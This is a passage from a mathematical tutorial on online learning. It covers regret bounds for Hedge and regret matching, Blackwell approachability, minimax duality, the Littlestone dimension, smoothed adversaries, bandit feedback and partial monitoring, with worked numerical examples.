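In an intermediate case, play ends after each round with a small known probability $\delta$. Calder and Drenska (2026), in *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts*, prove that the best possible regret guarantee is then at most $\sqrt{\pi\ln N/(8\delta)}$ in the limit of small $\delta$, and that this bound is asymptotically exact as the number of actions grows. For ten actions and an average of 1,000 rounds, the bound is about 30. This is less than the 34 for a fixed length of 1,000 rounds because regret grows with the square root of the length, and the average square root of a random length is smaller than the square root of its average.

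### How close Hedge comes to the lower bound

When $T$ is known, Hedge's bound matches the coin-flip lower bound for large $N$ and $T$, so no algorithm can guarantee regret of at most $c\sqrt{T\ln N}$ for all $N$ and $T$ with a constant $c$ smaller than Hedge's.

Better guarantees are possible for a few actions. Calder and Drenska (2026), in *The finite-horizon five-expert prediction problem*, show that the optimal regret for five actions is close to

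$$\frac{45\,\pi^{3/2}}{256\sqrt2}\,\sqrt T\;\approx\;0.692\sqrt T$$

for large $T$. Over 10,000 rounds the figures are:

| Actions | Optimal regret | Hedge's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 59 |
| 3 | 53 | 74 |
| 4 | 63 | 83 |
| 5 | 69 | 90 |

A sharper proof could not close these gaps completely. According to *An explicit solution of the five-expert prediction PDE* (2026), Gravin, Peres and Sivan proved that no algorithm in the multiplicative-weights family, which includes Hedge, matches the optimal constant.

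The optimal environment is harder to describe than the coin flips behind the general lower bound. For up to four actions, it can rank the actions by total loss and flip a coin to decide whether the odd-ranked or the even-ranked ones lose. Gravin, Peres and Sivan conjectured that this strategy, called COMB, was asymptotically optimal for any number of actions. Calder and Drenska show that with five actions, the environment should instead group the first-ranked action with the third, and the other three together. They also prove that with six or more, no fixed division by rank is always optimal. The best division must then also depend on the gaps between the totals, and the exact optimal regret is still unknown.

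### Regret as a vector

Blackwell's proof treats the regrets to all the actions as one vector. In round $t$, let

$$r_t(i)=\ell_t(p_t)-\ell_t(i)$$

be how much more the learner expects to lose than action $i$ does, and let $R_t$ be the sum of the vectors $r_1,\dots,r_t$. The learner's regret is the largest entry of $R_T$. It is at most zero exactly when the vector lies in the *nonpositive orthant*, the set of vectors with no positive entries. With two actions, this is the lower-left quarter of the plane.

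*Approachability* is the general problem of steering an average vector towards a target set. Two players repeatedly play a game in which each outcome is a vector, and a set is *approachable* if the first player can make the average outcome converge to it whatever the second player does. Blackwell's theorem, which Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove, covers closed convex targets. A target of this kind is approachable if and only if every half-space containing it is approachable. (A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary.)

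The proof gives an explicit strategy. Whenever the average is outside the target, the player finds the nearest point of the target and draws a boundary through it, perpendicular to the line from that point to the average. The player then chooses a mixed action whose expected outcome lies on the target's side of the boundary, whatever the opponent does. Each round therefore moves the average back towards the target, apart from a small overshoot.

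For regret, the nearest point of the orthant replaces every positive entry of $R_{t-1}$ with zero. The line to it has the direction $R_{t-1}^+$, the vector that keeps the positive entries and replaces the others with zero. The learner needs probabilities for which $R_{t-1}^+\cdot r_t\le0$, without knowing the losses. *Regret matching*, which *Conic Blackwell Algorithm* (2021) credits to Hart and Mas-Colell, plays each action in proportion to its positive regret:

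$$p_t(i)=\frac{R_{t-1}^+(i)}{\sum_jR_{t-1}^+(j)}.$$

If no regret is positive, the learner may play anything. Write $s$ for the sum in the denominator, so that $R_{t-1}^+(i)=s\,p_t(i)$. Then

$$R_{t-1}^+\cdot r_t=s\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_t(i)\big[\ell_t(p_t)-\ell_t(i)\big]$$
$$\phantom{R_{t-1}^+\cdot r_t}=s\big[\ell_t(p_t)-\ell_t(p_t)\big]=0.$$

The new regrets are at right angles to the positive part of the old ones, whatever the losses. The rest of the proof is Pythagoras's theorem. Writing $\|v\|$ for the length of a vector $v$,

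$$\|R_t^+\|^2\;\le\;\|R_{t-1}^++r_t\|^2\;=\;\|R_{t-1}^+\|^2+\|r_t\|^2\;\le\;\|R_{t-1}^+\|^2+N.$$

The first inequality holds because replacing negative regrets with zero before adding $r_t$ can only increase the positive part of the result. The last holds because each of the $N$ entries of $r_t$ is between −1 and 1. After $T$ rounds the squared length is at most $NT$, and no entry of a vector exceeds its length, so regret is at most

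$$\sqrt{NT}.$$

On the three rounds used for Hedge, regret matching first plays all three actions with equal probability, and its regrets become 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3. Only the first action has positive regret, so the learner plays it with certainty in round 2 and loses 1. The regrets are then 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3, so in round 3 it plays each of the first two actions with probability 1/2. Its total expected loss is 2.17. Its regret is 1.17, compared with a regret of 0.82 for Hedge.

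The proof also works if the learner uses the losses of the actions it drew. The new regrets are then at right angles to the old positive part only on average over the draw, but this is enough to bound the expected squared length by $NT$, and so the expected regret by $\sqrt{NT}$.

Regret matching and Hedge with a falling learning rate both have regret bounds that hold for every $T$, so both are Hannan consistent. By the Hoeffding–Azuma inequality, unlucky draws add more than $\sqrt{T\ln T}$ to the total loss with probability at most $1/T^2$. These probabilities have a finite sum over $T$, so with probability one this happens for only finitely many $T$. The regret bounds and $\sqrt{T\ln T}$ both go to zero when divided by $T$.

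### Fewer settings or more actions

Regret matching has no learning rate and doesn't need to know $T$ or the range of the losses. If every loss were 100 times larger, its probabilities would stay the same, whereas a Hedge learner with an unadjusted rate would react 100 times too strongly. The disadvantage is a much weaker guarantee when there are many actions:

| Guarantee | 2 actions, 10,000 rounds | 10 actions, 1,000 rounds | 1,000 actions, 10,000 rounds |
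|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge, $T$ known | 59 | 34 | 186 |
| Hedge, $T$ unknown | 83 | 48 | 263 |
| Regret matching | 141 | 100 | 3,162 |

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi describe a family of methods between regret matching and Hedge. If the learner chooses each action with probability proportional to its positive regret raised to the power $p-1$, the learner's regret is at most $\sqrt{(p-1)N^{2/p}\,T}$. Regret matching is the case $p=2$. Setting $p=2\ln N$ puts more of the probability on the actions with the largest regrets and cuts the bound for 1,000 actions from 3,162 to about 590. The bound then has the same logarithmic dependence on $N$ as Hedge's, with a larger constant, but the learner doesn't need to know $T$.

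Despite its weaker bound, regret matching is important in practice. *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (2026) describes it as the update rule inside counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard method for sequential games with private information, such as poker. Each decision in these games usually has only a few actions, so the factor $\sqrt N$ matters less.

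A popular variant, regret matching⁺, resets negative regrets to zero after every round. An action that did badly for a long time can then regain probability as soon as it starts doing well, without first offsetting a large negative regret. The proof above applies unchanged, since it already replaces negative regrets with zero. *Conic Blackwell Algorithm* reports that regret matching⁺ performs extremely well in practice at solving zero-sum games, although its theoretical rate is the same as that of regret matching.

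### Steering without a forecast

Both proofs depend on an identity that holds for any probabilities and any losses:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_t(i)\,r_t(i)=0.$$

The learner's regrets in a round always average to zero under its own probabilities $p_t$, so the regret vector can only move at right angles to $p_t$, which the learner chooses before it sees the losses. Each algorithm uses this to control a single number that limits the largest regret. Regret matching controls the squared length of $R_t^+$, and Hedge controls $\tfrac1\eta\ln\sum_i e^{\eta R_t(i)}$. Both algorithms point $p_t$ in the direction in which that number rises fastest, so the number grows only because its contours are curved. That growth is at most $N$ per round for regret matching and $\eta/8$ for Hedge.

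*An Online Convex Optimization Approach to Blackwell's Approachability* (2015) shows that Blackwell's strategy is equivalent to follow-the-leader with a penalty that keeps the choice from changing too abruptly.

The learner does not even need its exact regrets. *Solving Games with Functional Regret Estimation* (2014) analyses a version of regret matching that estimates the regrets by regression. If the estimated vector is never more than a distance $\varepsilon$ from the true one, regret is at most

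$$\sqrt{NT+2\varepsilon\sqrt N\,T}.$$

For ten actions, 1,000 rounds and $\varepsilon=1$, this is 128 instead of 100. The estimates concern only regrets the learner has already built up. Neither regret matching nor Hedge predicts which action will do well next, and their guarantees hold even if past losses are no help in predicting future ones.

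## How large a set of policies a learner can compete with

Hedge's regret bound grows with $\ln N$, so it gives no guarantee when the comparison class is infinite. Rules such as "predict rain when the pressure is below 1,000 hectopascals" form an infinite class, because each cut-off gives a different policy. A learner can compete with some infinite classes, as follow-the-leader does with the numbers between 0 and 1 in the number-guessing game. But no learner can compete with all the cut-off rules if the barometer is perfectly precise and an adversary chooses its readings. To determine which infinite classes a learner can compete with, we need an argument that covers all algorithms.

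### Letting the environment go first

We can treat the $T$ rounds as a zero-sum game in which the learner tries to minimise regret and the environment tries to maximise it. In a single round of bit prediction, as we have seen, a learner that announces its probabilities first cannot guarantee an expected regret below 1/2. If the environment goes first instead, it announces that the next bit will be 1 with probability $x$, and the learner guesses the likelier bit. The learner's expected regret is then the Bayes envelope, $\min(x,1-x)$. The environment maximises this by choosing $x=1/2$, which again gives an expected regret of 1/2. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees, under mild conditions, that the order of play makes no difference when both sides can randomise.

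Abernethy, Agarwal and colleagues (2009), in *A Stochastic View of Optimal Regret through Minimax Duality*, apply the theorem to all $T$ rounds, starting with the last. By then the earlier rounds are fixed, and the two players can swap places. The environment announces a distribution for $\ell_T$, and the learner plays the action with the smallest expected loss. Neither this choice nor the benchmark depends on what the learner did earlier, so the same swap works in round $T-1$, and so on back to round 1. Let $m_t(i)$ be the expected loss of action $i$ in round $t$, given the earlier rounds. The smallest expected regret that any causal algorithm can guarantee is then

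$$V_T=\max\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min_i m_t(i)-\min_i\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(i)\right],$$

where the maximum is over all random processes that could generate the losses. Both terms contain Hannan's Bayes envelope $\phi$. The first adds up its values at the announced distributions, and the second is $T$ times its value at the empirical distribution.

In the worst case, then, a learner gains nothing from being told the distribution of each next loss. This makes the regret much easier to bound. Let $i^*$ be the action that turns out best. The informed learner always plays the action with the smallest expected loss, so in round $t$ it expects to lose at most $m_t(i^*)$. Therefore

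$$V_T\;\le\;\max\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(m_t(i)-\ell_t(i)\big)\right].$$

Each bracket is the amount by which action $i$ lost less than expected through luck. This amount averages to zero for any one action, so regret remains only because the benchmark is the luckiest action.

For $N$ actions, we can bound this with the inequality of Hoeffding's that we used for Hedge. It implies that, for any $\lambda>0$, the exponential of $\lambda$ times an action's total luck averages at most $e^{\lambda^2T/8}$. The exponential of the largest total is at most the sum of all $N$ exponentials, so it averages at most $Ne^{\lambda^2T/8}$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\lambda$ gives

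$$V_T\;\le\;\frac{\ln N}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda T}{8},$$

and the best choice of $\lambda$ makes this $\sqrt{(T\ln N)/2}$. This is exactly Hedge's bound, but the proof never mentions Hedge or any other algorithm. The price is that it shows only that a good algorithm exists. The informed learner's strategy is no use in the original game, where nobody announces the distributions.

The formula also helps to show which environments are difficult. Abernethy and colleagues consider guessing numbers with absolute loss when the number in round $t$ is uniform between $(t-1)/T$ and $t/T$. Over 100 rounds, an informed learner who guesses the midpoint each time loses about 0.25 in total, while the best fixed guess is close to 0.5 and loses about 25. Regret is about −25 because the learner can follow the drift and a fixed guess cannot. Independent draws from one distribution never give the informed learner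 negative expected regret. For some comparison classes, however, a dependent process is far worse for the learner than any such independent draws.

### Coin flips on a tree

To deal with infinite classes, Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Online Learning via Sequential Complexities*, measure how well the best policy in a class can fit random labels. Suppose that the learner sees an observation in each round and predicts a bit $y_t$, which is a fair coin flip. The adversary may choose each observation after seeing the earlier flips. Its plan is therefore a tree, with one first observation, two possible second observations, four possible third ones, and so on. Every learner expects $T/2$ mistakes, so the largest regret that the adversary can force in this way is

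$$C_T=\max_{\text{trees}}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac T2-\min_{\pi}\,(\text{mistakes of }\pi)\right],$$

where $\pi$ ranges over the comparison class. Up to scaling, this is what Rakhlin and colleagues call the *sequential Rademacher complexity* of the class. (A Rademacher variable is a fair coin flip with the values +1 and −1.)

The optimal regret for predicting bits is at least $C_T$ and at most $2C_T$, so no environment can be more than twice as bad as coin flips on a suitable tree. The lower bound is immediate. To prove the upper bound, we replace each expected loss in the formula for luck with the loss on a second label, drawn independently from the same distribution. Since the two labels are interchangeable, we can flip a coin to decide which one counts as real. Separating them then leaves two copies of the coin-flip problem, which gives the factor of 2.

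The observations have to form a tree. If they were a fixed list, $C_T$ would become the ordinary Rademacher complexity, which statisticians use for independent data. Abernethy and colleagues had stated their bound with a fixed list and concluded that it covered every class learnable from independent data, but the cut-off rules are a counterexample.

This approach lets one prove regret bounds for complicated policies before anyone has found an algorithm. Rakhlin and colleagues did this for multi-layer neural networks with bounded weights, for which they knew of no online learning algorithm.

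### The Littlestone dimension

Labels chosen by coin flips cause the most regret when the class contains a perfect policy for every possible sequence of flips. A class *shatters* a tree of observations if, for every sequence of labels down the tree, some policy in the class predicts them all correctly. The *Littlestone dimension* $L$, which Nick Littlestone identified in the 1980s, is the depth of the deepest tree that the class shatters.

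Each of the $2^L$ paths through a shattered tree needs its own policy, so a class of $N$ policies has $L\le\log_2N$. An infinite class can also have a small $L$. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (Blanchard and Kpotufe, 2025) gives the example of the class of all policies that predict 1 for at most $k$ different observations, which has $L=k$.

If some policy in the class is always right, a learner can make at most $L$ mistakes. It keeps a list of the policies that have been right so far. At each observation, it splits the list into policies that predict 0 and policies that predict 1, and predicts with the part that has the larger Littlestone dimension. After a mistake, it keeps only the other part, which has a smaller dimension than the whole list. To see why, let $k$ be the dimension of the whole list. If both parts also had dimension $k$, each would shatter a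 tree of depth $k$, and joining the two trees under the current observation would give a tree of depth $k+1$ shattered by the whole list, which is impossible.

When no policy is perfect, this learner may discard the best one early on. *Multiclass Online Learning and Uniform Convergence* (2023) solves this by running many copies of the learner as experts. Each copy has its own set of at most $L$ rounds and discards policies only in those rounds. For any policy $\pi$, some copy discards policies exactly when $\pi$ is right and the copy is wrong. That copy never discards $\pi$, and the dimension of its list falls each time it discards policies, so there are at most $L$ such rounds. It therefore makes at most $L$ more mistakes than $\pi$. Hedge can then choose among the copies. For $L=5$ and 10,000 rounds, there are about $8\times10^{17}$ copies, far too many to run, but the regret is at most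 about 459.

For a lower bound, the adversary can take a shattered tree of depth $L$ and repeat each observation for $T/L$ rounds, with a fair coin flip as the label each time. It then follows the branch for whichever label was more common. Some policy predicts the majority label in every block, so each block adds $\sqrt{T/(2\pi L)}$ to the regret, for a total of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{LT}{2\pi}}.$$

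With $L=5$ and 10,000 rounds, this is 89.

The bound from Hedge grows like $\sqrt{LT\ln(T/L)}$, so the two bounds differ by a logarithmic factor as well as a constant. *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021) removed the logarithm and showed that the optimal regret for predicting bits is of order $\sqrt{LT}$. *Optimal Multiclass Online Regret with Arbitrary Label Spaces* (Ashkezari and Ben-David, 2026) proved the same rate for any number of labels, even infinitely many, with a suitable definition of $L$. The proof uses the minimax exchange on the finite list of experts, then compares policies with experts at finer and finer levels of accuracy. At the coarse levels, a much larger share of the experts matches a policy closely enough, so the regret bound doesn't need a term for the full size of the list at every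 level.

With infinitely many labels, the coin-flip measure can greatly overstate the regret. When each prediction is scored only as right or wrong, the sequential complexity can stay too high to give a useful bound even when $L=1$, although the regret is still of order $\sqrt T$.

Alon and colleagues also connect $L$ with sampling when later data depend on the earlier sample, as when a navigation app estimates traffic from a sample of drivers and its advice changes where people drive. They show that if an adversary picks each item after seeing which earlier ones entered the sample, a sample of fixed size can still give accurate frequencies for a whole family of subsets exactly when the family has finite Littlestone dimension. This problem is closely related to the luck in the minimax argument, since both depend on how far observed averages can stray from what they estimate.

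### A cut-off that no learner can find

The barometer's readings are now rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the comparison class contains every rule of the form "predict rain when the reading is at most $\theta$".

Suppose first that the readings are independent draws from one continuous distribution and that some cut-off is always right. The learner predicts rain only when the reading is at or below the highest reading seen so far on a rainy day. It makes a mistake only when a rainy day's reading is higher than on every earlier rainy day. Since the draws are interchangeable, this happens in round $t$ with probability at most $1/t$. The expected number of mistakes over 10,000 rounds is therefore less than 10, and the learner's rule requires no knowledge of the distribution.

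An adversary can make the same class impossible to learn. It shows the reading 0.5 and flips a coin for the weather. Rain means that the cut-off is at least 0.5, so the next reading is 0.75. A dry day means that the cut-off is lower, so the next reading is 0.25. The adversary continues to bisect whatever range is left:

| Round | Reading | Coin flip | Cut-offs still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | rain | 0.5 to 1 |
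| 2 | 0.75 | dry | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | dry | 0.5 to 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.5625 | rain | 0.5625 to 0.625 |

A cut-off of 0.6 is right in all four rounds. After any number of rounds, some cut-off has made no mistakes, while every learner is wrong half the time on average. The expected regret is therefore $T/2$, or 5,000 over 10,000 rounds. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) states the result for every class with infinite Littlestone dimension. The readings depend only on the coin flips, so the adversary could write out the whole sequence in advance, without watching the learner or knowing its algorithm.

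Statisticians measure a class by its *VC dimension* (after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis), the largest number of observations that the class can label in every possible way. It equals the Littlestone dimension when all nodes on the same level of the tree must hold the same observation. A class of policies that predict bits is learnable from independent draws exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Cut-offs have VC dimension 1, because no cut-off predicts rain at a high reading and a dry day at a lower one. Their Littlestone dimension is infinite, because the adversary can choose its next reading after each flip.

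The result depends on unlimited precision, since the remaining range is only $2^{-100}$ wide after 100 rounds. A barometer with 1,000 possible readings distinguishes only 1,001 cut-offs, so $L=9$. Over 10,000 rounds, Hedge's regret against them is at most 186, and with 64-bit readings it is still at most 471. A real learner with one barometer therefore never faces the impossible case, although greater precision lets an adversary force more regret.

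Smoothing the policies also helps. Rakhlin and colleagues show that the class is learnable under absolute loss if the predicted chance of rain falls steadily from 1 to 0 over a fixed range of readings. Very close readings then get nearly the same prediction, so no policy can fit opposite labels on them.

A weaker guarantee is possible when the cut-off is a fraction. The learner can list all the fractions and always use the first that has made no mistakes. If the true cut-off is 17th on the list, the learner makes at most 16 mistakes. No single bound holds for every fraction, and the bisecting adversary can still force 50 expected mistakes in 100 rounds. But for any one true cut-off, the average number of mistakes per round tends to zero. Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin (2026), in *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness*, note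 that this kind of guarantee exists for every class whose policies can be listed, provided that one of them is always right. *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* (2023) gives regret bounds for the case where no policy is perfect, and these depend on which policy the learner is compared with.

### Readings that the adversary cannot aim

The bisecting adversary's power comes from its choice of readings. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari, in *Online Learning: Stochastic and Constrained Adversaries* (2011), show that the difficulty of such problems depends on how the environment chooses the observations, regardless of how it chooses the labels. If the learner knew all 10,000 readings in advance, the cut-offs could label them in only 10,001 different ways, and Hedge's regret would be at most 215. If one cut-off were also always right, a majority vote of the cut-offs not yet proved wrong would make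 at most 13 mistakes. Under these two conditions, *A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning* (2023) gives a mistake bound of order $d\ln T$ for a class of VC dimension $d$.

A learner can rarely know the readings in advance. A milder remedy is to stop the adversary from aiming precisely. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) does this by requiring the distribution of each observation to be *$\sigma$-smooth*, meaning that its density is at most $1/\sigma$ times that of the uniform distribution. We met the same kind of limit among the perturbed-leader methods. The adversary still chooses each distribution with full knowledge of the past, but with $\sigma=0.01$ it has to spread each reading over at least 1 per cent of the scale. It can bisect the remaining range for about seven rounds, after which the range is narrower than 1 per cent of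 the scale and more and more readings land where the learner already knows the answer.

We can turn this into a regret bound by running Hedge on 10 million evenly spaced cut-offs. Its regret against them over 10,000 rounds is at most 284. Any other cut-off lies in a tiny gap between two of these, and disagrees with either one only on readings in that gap. So we need to know how many readings an adaptive adversary could put in the same gap.

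Haghtalab and colleagues answer this with a coupling, a way of generating the adversary's readings from simpler random numbers. For each reading, they draw a batch of uniform numbers and accept each with probability $\sigma$ times the adversary's density at that point. The first accepted number has exactly the distribution that the adversary chose. Each draw has an overall probability $\sigma$ of being accepted, so a batch of a few times $1/\sigma$ numbers almost always contains an accepted one. For $\sigma=0.01$ and batches of 1,833, the chance that any batch fails in 10,000 rounds is about 1 in 10,000. Otherwise, all the readings are among about 18 million independent uniform numbers, and the fullest of the 10 million gaps contains only about 13 of these. The total regret is then at most about 300, compared with the 5,000 that an unrestricted adversary can force.

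For any class of VC dimension $d$, they obtain regret of order

$$\sqrt{Td\ln(1/\sigma)},$$

ignoring smaller terms and other logarithmic factors, and prove a nearly matching lower bound. Going from $\sigma=0.01$ to one in a million raises this expression by a factor of only about 1.7. *Online Learning: Stochastic and Constrained Adversaries* had already shown that even exponentially small noise makes half-spaces, the version of cut-offs for several measurements, learnable. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (2022) uses the same kind of coupling for policies that predict real numbers.

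### How much restriction is enough

Smoothness is stronger than necessary. Blanchard and colleagues require only that sets which are small under some fixed distribution $\mu_0$ also have a small probability under everything the adversary may choose. Formally, every allowed distribution $\mu$ must satisfy

$$\mu(A)\le\rho(\mu_0(A))$$

for all sets $A$, where the function $\rho$ tends to zero at zero. The density $1/(2\sqrt x)$ on the unit interval, for example, is unbounded near zero and so is not $\sigma$-smooth for any $\sigma$. But a set of length $u$ never has a probability above $\sqrt u$, so the weaker condition holds.

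They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the learner to handle every class of finite VC dimension. When it fails, the adversary can put some fixed probability $\varepsilon$ on any one of infinitely many separate regions. It can then treat the regions as points on a line and bisect them as before, which forces a number of mistakes proportional to $\varepsilon T$. Cut-off rules, with the observations arranged in a suitable order, therefore require as strong a condition as all the other classes together.

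A learner interested in one particular class may need only a weaker restriction on the adversary. Blanchard and Kpotufe show that a restriction makes half-spaces learnable exactly when it makes cut-offs along each direction learnable. They also find one algorithm that succeeds under every such restriction without knowing which applies. Liu and Roy (2026), however, show in *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure* that not knowing the distribution that defines smoothness can make a problem harder. They study learners who predict probabilities and whose loss is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. The problem is harder for some natural classes, even when the labels come from a policy in the class.

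*Learning with Simulators* instead allows the observations to depend on one another in any way but lets the learner simulate them. The true labelling rule is fixed before the observations are drawn, which excludes the bisecting adversary, whose readings and final cut-off both come from the same coin flips. If the true rule is in the comparison class and the simulator is exact, the learner can reduce its regret to order $d\ln T$ by simulating enough complete sequences.

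*Learning with Simulators* shows that if the true rule may lie outside the class and the simulator can generate only complete sequences, regret can grow in proportion to $T$ even when the VC dimension $d$ is 1. Regret returns to order $\sqrt{dT}$ if the simulator can continue from the observations so far, as a weather model can start from today's conditions. The learner uses it to simulate the remaining rounds, much as the algorithm from Cover's theorem uses coin flips in place of future outcomes.

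## When the learner sees less, or changes the sequence by acting

The guarantees so far assume that the learner sees the loss of every action after each round, and that those losses would have been the same if it had played the fixed policy instead. A learner that sees fewer of the losses can usually still approach Hannan's benchmark, but more slowly. If the losses depend on the learner's earlier actions, approaching the benchmark can be a mistake.

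### One loss per round

A commuter who drives one route doesn't find out how long the others would have taken. This is bandit feedback, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", whose payout a gambler can learn only by pulling the arm. The benchmark is still the total loss of the best fixed action, but the learner never sees most of the losses that make it up. Even after the last round, it can't work out its own regret. (Bit prediction does not have this difficulty, because a learner who knows whether its guess was right also knows whether the other guess was.)

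Hedge needs a loss for every action. The learner can supply one by dividing the loss it sees by the probability with which it chose the action, and using zero for the rest:

$$\hat\ell_t(i)=\begin{cases}\ell_t(i)/p_t(i)&\text{if } I_t=i,\\[2pt]0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

These *importance-weighted* estimates are crude but correct on average. If the commuter takes a route with probability 0.2 and its loss is 0.6, the estimate is 0.6/0.2 = 3 when the commuter takes it and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.6. Auer and colleagues introduced *Exp3*, short for "exponential weights for exploration and exploitation", which runs Hedge on these estimates. While Exp3 neglects an action, that action's estimated total loss stays the same and the others rise, so Exp3 eventually tries it again.

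The proof for Hedge needs one change. Hoeffding's inequality requires losses between 0 and 1, but an estimate can be as large as $1/p_t(i)$. For any nonnegative estimates,

$$\ln\sum_{i=1}^N p_t(i)e^{-\eta\hat\ell_t(i)}\;\le\;-\eta\sum_{i=1}^N p_t(i)\hat\ell_t(i)+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_{i=1}^N p_t(i)\hat\ell_t(i)^2.$$

The squares in the last sum look dangerous, since a rarely chosen action can have an enormous estimate. But action $i$ contributes to the sum only when the learner draws it, which happens with probability $p_t(i)$. Its average contribution is therefore

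$$p_t(i)\cdot p_t(i)\cdot\frac{\ell_t(i)^2}{p_t(i)^2}=\ell_t(i)^2\le1,$$

and the whole sum averages at most $N$. With full information it would be at most 1. The rest of the proof is the same as before, and *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* arrives at a regret of at most

$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta NT}{2},\qquad\text{or}\qquad\sqrt{2NT\ln N}$$

for the best $\eta$. With ten routes and 1,000 mornings this is 215, compared with 34 for Hedge. With 1,000 actions and 10,000 rounds it is 11,754, which is more than the number of rounds and so guarantees nothing, while Hedge's bound is 186.

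The factor $\sqrt N$ is unavoidable. Suppose every action loses 1 with probability 1/2, except a secret one whose probability of loss is lower by about $\sqrt{N/T}$. The learner can try each action only $T/N$ times on average, too few to detect a difference of that size, so its expected loss exceeds the best action's by about $\sqrt{N/T}$ in most rounds, or $\sqrt{NT}$ in total. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) proves a lower bound of $\sqrt{NT}/20$. Audibert and Bubeck removed the logarithm from the upper bound with a different weighting rule, so the optimal regret is of order $\sqrt{NT}$.

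Exp3's bound is on pseudo-regret, which can be far below expected regret when the adversary adapts. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's lemma does not extend the bound to expected regret, because Exp3's probabilities depend on the actions it drew. The survey describes a variant called Exp3.P, which biases the estimates towards rarely chosen actions and mixes in some uniform exploration. Its expected regret is at most $5.15\sqrt{NT\ln N}+\sqrt{NT/\ln N}$ against any adversary. For ten actions and 100,000 rounds that is about 8,500, roughly four times Exp3's bound on pseudo-regret.

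Bandit feedback also changes the regret a learner can guarantee against a set of policies. Suppose a clinic has two treatments and 1,000 policies for choosing between them from a patient's record. The outcome of one treatment is evidence about every policy that recommended it. If the learner ignored this and treated each policy as a separate action, 10,000 patients would be too few for any guarantee. Exp4, an extension of Exp3, uses this shared evidence. For $K$ actions and $N$ policies, its regret is at most $\sqrt{2KT\ln N}$, so the number of policies still affects the bound only through its logarithm. Here the bound is 526.

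Regret depends more on how many losses the learner sees than on how they are spread across rounds. If a learner may ask for the losses of all $N$ actions but in only $m$ rounds, the optimal regret is of order $T\sqrt{\ln N/m}$. With $m=T/N$ this is $\sqrt{NT\ln N}$, so with ten actions, seeing all ten losses in a tenth of the rounds is about as good as seeing one loss in every round.

### Feedback that doesn't reveal the loss

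Sometimes the learner doesn't even see its own loss. A shop that sets a price finds out whether the customer bought, but not how much more the customer would have paid. *Partial monitoring* covers all such problems with finitely many actions and outcomes. The learner knows in advance the loss and the signal that each action produces for each outcome, but then sees only the signal.

Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, use a simple spam filter as an example. Labelling a message wrongly costs 1 and labelling it correctly costs nothing, but the filter gets no feedback on either label. It can also answer "don't know", which costs $c$ and reveals whether the message was spam. The optimal regret depends on $c$:

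| Cost of "don't know" | Growth of the optimal regret |
|---|---|
| 0 | no regret |
| above 0, at most 1/2 | $\sqrt T$, apart from logarithms |
| above 1/2 | $T^{2/3}$ |
| option not available | $T$ |

If $c$ is below 1/2, "don't know" is the best fixed action when spam and genuine mail are about equally common, so the filter adds little regret by gathering information when it is least sure which label to use. If $c$ is above 1/2, every look adds at least $c-1/2$ more loss than the better label would. Looking $m$ times adds regret of order $m$ and leaves an error of order $1/\sqrt m$ in the estimated share of spam, which can add regret of $T/\sqrt m$ over the remaining rounds. These two amounts of regret are equal when $m=T^{2/3}$, or about 464 looks in 10,000 rounds.

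Without the third option, no algorithm can have vanishing regret. The filter gets the same feedback on a sequence that is all spam as on one with no spam, so it behaves the same way on both. Its expected mistakes on the two sequences therefore add up to $T$, so it makes at least $T/2$ expected mistakes on one of them, while the best fixed label makes none.

These four growth rates are the only ones possible. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011) proved this for games with two outcomes, leaving out certain "degenerate" cases, and Lattimore and Szepesvári completed the classification for all finite games. The filter with $c=1/2$ is degenerate because "don't know" is then optimal only if exactly half the messages are spam.

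Hannan consistency is still possible in the hopeless games if we weaken the benchmark. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019) notes that Rustichini, who introduced finite partial monitoring in 1999, developed Hannan consistent algorithms for it. The paper also mentions an alternative definition of regret that compares the learner only with what is achievable given its feedback. A filter that never gets feedback can meet that standard by flipping a coin for each message.

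### Zero regret against tit-for-tat

The second premise fails whenever the environment responds to what the learner does. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and the learner's payoffs are:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Learner cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Learner defects | 5 | 1 |

Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the opponent plays *tit-for-tat*, cooperating first and then copying the learner's previous move. A learner who always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104. To calculate its regret, we hold the opponent's moves fixed at one cooperation followed by 99 defections. Against those moves, always cooperating would have earned 3, so always defecting was the best fixed action and the regret is zero. But a learner who had actually cooperated in every round would have earned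 300, because the opponent would have cooperated too.

| Learner | Earned | Best fixed action, opponent's moves unchanged | Best fixed action, opponent responding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 104 | 104 | 300 |
| Always cooperates | 300 | 500 | 300 |

The learner who earned 300 has a regret of 200 because always defecting would have earned 500 against an opponent who kept cooperating regardless, though the actual opponent would not have done so.

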